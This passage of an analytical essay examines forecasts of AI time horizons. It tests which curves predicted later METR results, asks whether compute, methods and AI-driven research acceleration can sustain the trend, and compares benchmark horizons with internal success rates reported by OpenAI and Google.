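| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

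The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on some date. The data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contain almost no information about when that date would be. A commenter from METR suggested that the models since 2019 would rule out some of the shapes, but adding those models barely changed how well the four shapes fitted.

The score used in that comparison is calculated by hiding one result at a time and predicting it from all the others, including results for later models, so it measures how well a curve fills gaps in the data. Forecasters need to know how well the curve predicts results beyond the data, which can be tested by hiding the latest models' results and predicting them from earlier ones.

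METR has measured more capable models since Ge and colleagues used their 15, so forecasts from those 15 can be checked against later results. The table shows four curves and their forecasts for later models. The curves are fitted to all 15 horizons, except in the last row, which uses only the ten from 2024 and 2025. The miss is in doublings, so a forecast of half or twice the measured value counts as 1.

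| Curve | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Best public models, November 2026 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.8 h | 12 h | 27 h | |
| S-curve, fitted in minutes | 2.8 h | 3.0 h | 3.4 h | 1.9 |
| Straight line since 2019 | 2.3 h | 2.9 h | 7.7 h | 1.7 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | 3.2 h | 4.5 h | 17 h | 0.9 |
| Straight line since 2024 | 3.7 h | 5.4 h | 22 h | 0.6 |

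Every forecast was too low. The S-curve was slightly closer than METR's long-run line for both Claude models, and fell clearly behind only in November, when its forecast was three doublings too low. In February there was little evidence for preferring either one. The long-run line did almost as badly overall, so the S-curve's failure doesn't show that the original seven-month trend was right.

The measured values come from three task suites, which adds noise to the comparison. That noise is too small to explain the S-curve's poor result, but it could reverse the order of the last two rows. A single straight line also predicted the results of later models less accurately than the alternatives on three of the four measures that Epoch AI tested.

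These cases point to a sound procedure. Before looking at the newest results, the forecaster lists the candidate curves, including at least a straight line, a line with one bend, an S-curve and an accelerating curve. The forecaster fits them all to the logarithms of the same data, using the same rule and leaving out the latest models, then measures each curve's average error on those models in doublings. Repeating this with earlier cut-off dates keeps one lucky release from deciding the result. The forecaster can drop a curve that misses by two or three doublings more than its rivals, but should keep one that misses by only a third of a doubling more, because the error in a single measured horizon is often larger than that.

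The published forecast should then give the results of every remaining curve. In the table above, the straight line since 2024 gives a 50% horizon of about 145 hours in November 2027 and the quadratic gives about 115, so the choice between them hardly matters for the coming year. *AI 2027*'s curve without the research speed-up also remains, since it was only about one doubling too high in November 2026. It gives an 80% horizon of about 690 hours in November 2027, while the straight line and the quadratic imply between 20 and 30 hours if the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon. This gap is far larger than METR's measurement error, so one more year of models should show whether the doublings are getting shorter at the rate in *AI 2027*'s curve.

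## Checking whether the causes of the trend will last

Past results show a slowdown only after it has begun, but examining the causes of a trend can sometimes give earlier warning. For example, the clock speed of computer processors stopped doubling around 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling.

### The doubling that stopped

Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, ran at 740 kHz, or 740,000 cycles a second. By the end of 2004, Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 GHz, or 3.8 billion cycles a second. Clock speed had doubled 12.3 times in 33 years, or once every 32 months. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6.2 GHz in short bursts. At the old pace, they would have reached about 670 GHz. Yet the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, doubling about every two years between the Pentium 4, which had 125 million, and Apple's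 M3 Max, from 2023, which has 92 billion (though the M3 Max is also a larger chip).

The reason was heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Each new generation shrank the transistor's length and width by about 30%, so twice as many fitted on the same area. C fell by 30% and engineers raised f by about 40%. As long as they could also cut V by 30%, each transistor used half as much power and the chip ran no hotter. But at around one volt, transistors leak too much current when they are switched off, so the voltage stopped falling. With V fixed, each transistor used as much power as before, and the heat from a given area doubled with every generation.

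Observers could have seen the slowdown in clock speeds coming. The physics had been known for decades, and manufacturers published the voltage and power of their chips. In 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that on current trends, chips would within a few years give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. Extending a line through past clock speeds would not have revealed the problem. Nobody could have predicted the exact year, since better cooling and circuit design could delay the slowdown. It would also have been wrong to conclude that computing was about to stop improving, because manufacturers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once, as the chips that train today's AI models do.

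### What has been growing

The time horizon depends on inputs, not on a law of physics. AI companies have been spending more on computing power ("compute") and researchers, and have been finding better methods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count compute and investment among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. Compute depends on the economics of hardware, and investors are risking their own money.

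The revenue figures below come from Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and exclude Google's Gemini. The other rates come from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which takes its figures for training compute and staff from Epoch AI.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier model | 4 to 5 times |
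| OpenAI's staff | 1.6 times |
| Better methods | About 3.5 times (95% interval 1.9 to 37) |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies | 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, 8 times annualised in early 2026 |

As methods improve, companies need about 3.5 times less compute each year to get the same result. Multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the methods gives "effective compute", which grew about 14-fold a year if training compute grew fourfold.

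Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon rises with effective compute to the power 0.454. Effective compute growing 14-fold a year would therefore multiply the horizon by 3.3 a year, which matches the old trend's doubling time of seven months. This match is expected because they inferred the rate of improvement in methods from the growth in horizons. The doubling time would have been about 13 months if only compute had grown and about 15 months if only methods had improved, so the two contributed about equally to the old trend.

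Data are harder to summarise in one rate because their quality matters as well as their amount. They can still limit a model's performance, as happened with the Llama 3.1 family that Whitfill and colleagues studied. Meta trained the small and large versions on the same collection of text, and the largest gained less from its extra compute than expected from the trend among the smaller ones.

### When the logarithmic axis is the horizontal one

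Many charts show a model's score against the compute that went into it, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. If the points form a straight line, the formula is

S = a + b · log10 C

where S is the score and C the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b points. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes such returns as having to double the inputs for one improvement, then double them again for the same improvement.

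Suppose that b is 5 points and the first model costs $10 million to train:

| Score | Training cost | Extra cost of the last 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | – |
| 105 | $100 million | $90 million |
| 110 | $1 billion | $900 million |
| 115 | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 120 | $100 billion | $90 billion |

On the chart, these five models are evenly spaced along a straight line, so progress doesn't seem to be getting harder. A chart of the same scores by date would be straight only if spending grew exponentially. Each 5-point gain takes 20 months if spending grows fourfold a year, and 40 months if it only doubles. If spending levels off, even at $100 billion a year, the score stops rising unless methods improve or compute gets cheaper.

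In a series of essays, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI has improved so quickly because companies have scaled up their resources explosively, and that the return on those resources is poor. OpenAI researchers published a scaling law in 2020 in which a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. Companies can't keep scaling up explosively for long. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute and quadruples the amount it uses every year, its annual bill passes $10 trillion in five years unless compute gets cheaper.

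One reply is that the return on compute depends on how we measure the output. If the horizon rises in proportion to compute to the power 0.454, the same millionfold increase that halves the loss makes the horizon about 500 times as long. That would take it from five-minute tasks to tasks of a working week, which sounds like a much bigger gain than halving the loss. Ord's point still holds in a weaker form, because compute has to grow 4.6-fold for each doubling of the horizon if methods don't improve.

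Companies can also afford exponentially rising costs for as long as revenue keeps up, and Todd's figures show revenue growing faster than training compute. But total revenue growth sped up partly because Anthropic's share increased. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it earns most of the revenue.

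Ord also applies the argument to the cost of running the models. METR's time horizons now grow about tenfold a year. If the cost of having an AI do a task at the limit of its horizon also grows tenfold, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. If the cost grows 20-fold, that relative cost doubles each year, and METR's chart increasingly shows what AI can do regardless of cost. Plotting the longest task an AI can complete for, say, a tenth of a person's wage would show how much of the trend is explained by rising relative cost.

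### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues turned the link between compute and horizons into a forecasting model with two equations. One makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Here C is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. The other describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find.

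Over time, the growth rate of the methods A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute E. If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, training compute C and experiment compute E grow at the same rate as total compute, and A grows at a rate proportional to it. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law, which makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. If compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves, and the horizon's doubling time goes from seven months to 14.

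Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. On logarithmic axes, horizon against compute was close to a straight line over a roughly 10,000-fold range. The line flattened somewhat at the top, partly because the Llama models all had the same training text. After a correction for this, a single slope explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%. The researchers don't consider two families decisive.

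The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. With this slowdown, a 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years.

A slowdown delays more distant milestones longer because more of the doublings happen after it begins. If the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14 in 2028, a level two doublings beyond the 2028 level comes 14 months late, and a level ten doublings beyond it comes almost six years late. If the flattening in the test data is real, it would lengthen the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

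So far, horizons have grown much faster than the model predicts. The model assumes steady growth from 2019 to 2025, but METR's estimates show that the pace roughly doubled around 2024. With the exponent of 0.454, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, methods would have had to improve about 40-fold a year. Perhaps they did, or perhaps extra compute began to lengthen horizons more once companies used it to train models to reason. Either way, a forecast that fixes the exponent from older data can miss a change like this.

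The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is also ahead of the forecast. Even if it doubled only every 14 months from now on, it would reach a working month around the end of 2029. But the main prediction remains untested, because the slowdown in compute was not due until about 2028.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that research is limited by compute, not by the number of researchers. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not account for AI doing the research itself, and they say their model stops being accurate if AI research lets methods improve without more compute.

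### The slowdown that reinforcement learning was supposed to bring

The early-2026 forecast of a slowdown by 2027 relied on a different limit. Since 2024, companies have put much more compute into reinforcement learning. It started as a very small share of their training compute, so they could increase it far faster than the total.

Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning takes 1% of it. Raising that share to 10% in a year gives reinforcement learning 40 times as much compute. If the share is already 50%, raising it to 100% gives only eight times as much. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total. If the rising share shortened the doubling time from seven months to three and a half, the old pace should return when the share stops rising.

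The forecaster expected growth to start slowing in 2026 and to return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. In that case, two years of faster growth would have made models' horizons about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend. Unlike Ord, the forecaster also concluded that progress may depend less on compute than people had assumed, because companies got these extra gains without their compute costs rising any faster than before.

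By November 2026, neither METR's doubling time nor scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) showed the predicted slowdown, though the forecast period does not end for another year. The limit follows from arithmetic and will apply at some point, unless something else is now driving the growth.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The forecaster had named one such possibility, that AI would start to speed up research inside AI companies. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR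 took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

METR's main measurement is a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

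METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and that other factors mattered more when it began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version wouldn't necessarily settle the matter.

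The scores are also consistent with a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models make this harder to argue, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. That would still be a substantial speed-up, but extending the new slope gives a lower forecast than extending a line that treats the jump as part of the slope.

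Anthropic's own estimates were not far from METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

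### How much faster the researchers must be working

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better methods, so if training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra growth has to come from methods. At the old rates, training compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved 3.5-fold, so effective compute grew 14-fold. Doubling that growth rate on a logarithmic scale means growing by a factor of 14², or 196, a year. Training compute supplies a factor of 4, so methods have to supply a factor of 49, which means they improve 3.1 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

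Better methods require both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two are equally important and the pace of discovery is proportional to √(L · E), where L is the researchers' work and E is the compute for experiments. If E stays the same, a pace 3.1 times as fast requires about 9.6 times as much work. Cotra puts the required increase in work at four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten by now because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models speed them up about 12-fold.

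The agreement between these numbers is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the overall speed-up is 1.4 instead of 2, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast and the researchers' work has to grow only 3.4-fold. Kwa (2026) instead started from the amount of code merged at Anthropic, where people merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

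The most important question for extrapolation is whether the acceleration compounds, as better models speed up research and so produce better models sooner. Cotra writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But as ideas get harder to find, AI has to multiply researchers' work by an ever larger factor just to keep progress at its new rate. If the factor stayed at ten, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace.

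*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. METR also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told METR they saw early signs of this. The evidence that Anthropic's pace has increased is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it will keep increasing.

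### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, though AI was automating some parts of the process with humans still involved.

Automating part of a job can speed up the whole job only a little. If programming takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.4 times as fast, because it still needs 73% of the original time. Nearly all of that time is spent on things AI didn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

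The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported on 29 November that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was referring to AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors. His remark is compatible with the October report, because AI may do a large share of the work while the overall pace stays the same, if each further improvement also takes more work. The situation may also have changed since October. We can't tell which from an interview remark without a measured rate, so the October report remains the better evidence on Google's pace.

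The findings from Anthropic and Google could both be right, since companies use AI differently and start from different positions. They are also hard to compare, because an outside organisation assessed Anthropic, while Google assessed itself. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and recommend that companies track it with standardised measures. These measures would need to include each model's training compute as well as its score to be useful to outsiders. If scores rise faster while compute grows at the old rate, methods are improving faster, and AI is a likely reason. If compute growth has sped up too, the faster trend will last only as long as companies can keep paying for the extra compute.

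## Comparing benchmark trends with real work

In November 2026, the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Those tasks come with full instructions, and a program can mark the answers. Much ordinary work has neither feature, so AI may do worse at it. If the time horizon for real work is shorter by a fixed factor, AI reaches each level later but improves just as fast. If the factor is growing, AI also improves more slowly at real work, and the delay gets longer with each new level.

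### How METR's tasks differ from a day's work

On its results page, METR explains why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job. Its task times come from people new to a project, and someone familiar with the project would finish an eight-hour task sooner. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

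The 2025 paper that introduced time horizons lists further differences between METR's tasks and real work. In the tasks, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, resources are seldom scarce, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Suppose a company wants its billing system to accept a new currency. As a METR task, this would come with a specification and a test program. At the company, an engineer has to ask the finance department how to round the amounts, finds that another team is changing the same database, and can't risk sending customers wrong invoices.

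METR's staff have tried to correct readers who overlook such differences. In a 22 January 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa responds to misinterpretations of the time horizon. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx as saying that people read too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways".

A 50% success rate also leaves a lot of work for people. By METR's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon and a slope like GPT-5's completes 73% of eight-hour tasks. Suppose an engineer takes two hours to check each result, and eight hours to do the task from scratch if the AI failed. The engineer then spends an average of 2 + 0.27 · 8, or about 4.2 hours per task, so the AI saves almost half of their time. If a program does the checking, the average falls to 2.2 hours. At a 50% success rate, the engineer would average 6 hours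 per task when checking the results and 4 hours when a program checks them.

### Messier tasks, stricter marking and other fields

METR rated its tasks on 16 "messiness factors" that make real work harder. Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. The best of those models had a horizon of less than an hour, so the 30% figure is out of date. METR also found that performance improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy subsets of tasks. For tasks in METR's suite, then, messiness made AI less successful without clearly slowing its progress.

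Stricter grading also lowers success rates. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Agents might get more of their changes accepted if they received more human feedback.

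METR's 2025 study of other fields found exponential trends similar to the one for software, but with different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If one field's horizon is a thousandth of another's and both double every 3.6 months, the first field is about ten doublings, or three years, behind.

The rates also vary, even within programming. Horizons doubled every five months on WeirdML and in under three months on SWE-bench Verified. Over two years, those rates would multiply horizons 28-fold and more than 256-fold, respectively.

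### Work that needs judgment

METR's update of November 2026 included tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

A score of zero on designing evaluations doesn't show whether the models are close to producing a useful one. METR could learn more by also rating how much work each design would need before a researcher could use it. Scoring arguments allows a direct comparison with people, though a model could be good at that but poor at choosing a research project.

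Progress on such work may be slower. Companies have used reinforcement learning to improve their models' programming and mathematics. This method is easiest to apply when a program can check each answer, and harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction.

METR (2026) drew a similar distinction when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

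### Witkin's criticism of the human times

Witkin mainly criticizes the human times. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly. Witkin also estimates that METR had about three successful timings per task.

Hourly pay gave people less reason to work slowly than it might seem, because METR also paid a bonus to the fastest person on each task. The bonus equaled the hourly rate multiplied by the average time. With three people per task, each had roughly a one in three chance of winning it, so its expected value was about a third of the pay for an average attempt. Someone who lost that chance by slowing down would earn more only if they added more than a third of the average time.

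Witkin's strongest evidence comes from a test on METR's own code. The engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. If the same ratio held across METR's whole suite, the 27-hour horizon would equal 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for an experienced maintainer.

Defenders of the chart replied that an error affecting every task equally delays the trend but leaves the doubling time unchanged. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 is 4.2, so at 3.6 months per doubling the delay is between 8 and 15 months. Witkin answers that the error isn't equal across tasks, because specialists probably save proportionally more time on long ones, and that correcting for this would lengthen the doubling time.

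Suppose maintainers are 5 times faster on one-hour tasks and 18 times faster on 27-hour tasks. Growth from 1 to 27 hours on METR's chart would then correspond to growth from 12 to 90 minutes of maintainer time, or 2.9 doublings instead of 4.8. A doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 5.9 months, and the horizon would still quadruple every year.

Another of Witkin's points would have the opposite effect. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that overhead would shorten short tasks more than long ones, so horizons would be growing faster than METR estimates.

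Others replied that METR's confidence intervals already covered these problems. Witkin correctly objected that the intervals treated the human times as exact, and he expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler later included that uncertainty, the intervals widened only slightly and the doubling time hardly changed. The reanalysis couldn't correct for METR's choice of recruits, so it doesn't show whether specialists gain more on long tasks.

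Witkin also worries that models have memorised answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families Witkin could identify in the suite, 11 had published solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. When Barry excluded the public tasks, the results changed little for most models, but this check didn't cover private tasks whose solutions are online.

Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. One reader commented that it clearly contains some information, and asked critics to predict exactly where it would fail to generalise. Another thought the units mattered less than the steady growth. Both have a point, but anyone who uses the chart to predict when AI could replace a particular employee needs the units to be right.

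### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published data on the tasks its researchers give to AI agents, and describes its method in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). For each session, an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and points on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

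This method covers real requests, but it has weaknesses that METR's doesn't have. Nobody times a person on the same task, and an AI decides whether another AI succeeded. Researchers also choose what to delegate. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", including for some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines this intern as working on well-defined tasks under human direction, so its agents could meet the goal and still often fail when they work alone.

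The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives newer figures from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November. They count only tasks that agents completed without help. The last column shows what METR's formula predicts for a model with a 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Prediction from METR's curve |
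|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 86% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 78% |

We can estimate a horizon from these figures by treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. In October the odds of success were 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.54 for the longer ones. Doubling the length therefore divided the odds by 1.58, so the slope is

β = log2(1.58) = 0.66

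With this slope, the 50% horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes. The same calculation for March gives a slope of 1.0 and a horizon of 51 minutes. The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months. METR's figure of 27 hours is 12 times OpenAI's October figure.

Part of that gap may come from the organisations counting different people's hours. If the classifier estimates the time of a researcher who knows OpenAI's code, and that researcher is 5 to 18 times faster than a newcomer, then 2 hours 13 minutes of the researcher's time would equal about 11 to 40 hours for METR's contractors. That range includes METR's 27 hours. But that speed difference comes from METR's code and may not be the same at OpenAI.

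Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, so a single time horizon for all of OpenAI's research hides variation between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. If both kinds of task were equally long and METR's slope applied, the time horizon for the checks would be about 20 times as long as for the coding tasks, or 4.3 doublings.

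Anthropic's published figures can't be compared in the same way. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. An AI could lead a growing share of the work and still need frequent help, so this percentage can't be converted into a horizon.

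### Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 times

On 21 November, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside AI companies contradict extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate METR-style 80% horizons for the models at OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam took Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October.

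Naam also gives much larger ratios, based on an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratio of 33 uses an estimate for the models at each company, while the ratio of 133 uses an estimate for the frontier, so the difference between them doesn't mean that the gap quadrupled.

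With GPT-5's slope, METR's November result implies an 80% horizon of only about 5 hours, which suggests that 26.7 hours is too high. Replacing the converted score with this estimate reduces each larger ratio by more than 80%, to about 25 for OpenAI and 33 for Google, close to Naam's smaller pair. Naam is still right that there is a large gap.

An addendum to Naam's post discusses three objections. One is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Converting it to hours does add a large error, because the result depends on how many ECI points equal one doubling of the horizon. The best ECI score rose by 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. That is 4.8 doublings at 5 points per doubling but 4 at 6 points, which makes the estimated horizon 1.7 times shorter.

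Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, but public scores don't show a lead large enough to explain the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was only 5 points above GPT-6 Astra in early November. Anthropic could have stronger unreleased models, but it hasn't published comparable data on their success rates.

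The objection about impossible tasks matters most at 80% success. METR designs its tasks so that they are clear and can be scored. A researcher may ask for something that nobody could do, for example because the necessary data don't exist. Suppose a model has a 27-hour horizon on possible tasks, with GPT-5's slope, and always fails the impossible ones:

| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
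|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 h | 4 h 55 min |
| 10% | 21 h | 2 h 6 min |
| 15% | 17 h | 54 min |
| 19% | 15 h | 7 min |
| 20% | 14 h | None |

If about 18% or 19% of requests were impossible, a model's 80% horizon would fall from 5 hours to 12 minutes. But the model would still complete about 70% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents completed 46%. So impossible tasks could explain much of the gap at 80% success, but not all of OpenAI's result.

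Reviewers who reject a fixed share of otherwise successful work have the same effect on the measured horizon. If they reject half of it regardless of task length, an AI can never reach 80% success, however capable it becomes. It is therefore better to compare success rates on tasks of the same length, or at least to report the gap at 50% success as well.

### A constant gap and a widening gap

Suppose METR's horizon doubles every T months and the horizon for real work is always g times shorter. Like any constant factor, this shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so real work reaches any given level later by

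delay = T · log2 g

The table applies this to the gap of 12 at 50% success and to Naam's ratios. The doubling times are METR's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 197 days for the period since 2019.

| Constant gap | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 131 days | Delay at 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 3.6 | 13 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 33 times | 5.0 | 18 months | 22 months | 33 months |
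| 41 times | 5.4 | 19 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| 133 times | 7.1 | 25 months | 30 months | 46 months |
| 177 times | 7.5 | 27 months | 32 months | 48 months |

If growth stays fast, even a very large constant gap causes a fairly short delay. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 133-fold gap causes only seven months more delay than a 33-fold gap. Someone predicting when AI will do month-long research projects would need to move the date a year or two later, but could keep the same growth rate.

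If the horizon for real work doubles more slowly, every R months, the gap itself doubles every

R · T / (R − T)

months. With T at 3.6 and R at 5, that is about 13 months. Here is how long real work would take to go from OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes to a working month of 167 hours, at 50% success. METR's horizon, starting from 27 hours, would get there in about nine months.

| Doubling time for real work | Time to reach one month | Gap by then |
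|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22 months | 12 times |
| 5 months | 31 months | 66 times |
| 7.2 months | 45 months | About 930 times |

Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A curve fitted to the two success rates for March and October also suggests slow growth, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 to 16 minutes. But that estimate extends the curve far below the two-to-eight-hour tasks it is based on. If agents had completed 44% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 9 minutes, and if they had completed 48%, it would be 26 minutes. OpenAI's success rates for shorter tasks would give a more reliable estimate.

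On the longer tasks, the gap hardly changed. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, and with GPT-5's slope, the odds of success should triple in seven months. OpenAI's odds rose 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The fitted 50% horizon, which uses OpenAI's own slopes, grew somewhat more slowly, doubling every five months. Neither calculation shows the near-standstill that appears at 80%.

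Impossible tasks alone wouldn't widen the gap. If their share stays fixed below 20%, the 80% horizon is shorter by a constant factor and still grows at the same rate as METR's. But the share could rise if researchers try more ambitious requests as models improve. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could hide some progress. The researchers may also have learned which tasks agents do well, which would exaggerate progress. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI can't separate the effect of better models from that of better choices about what to delegate.

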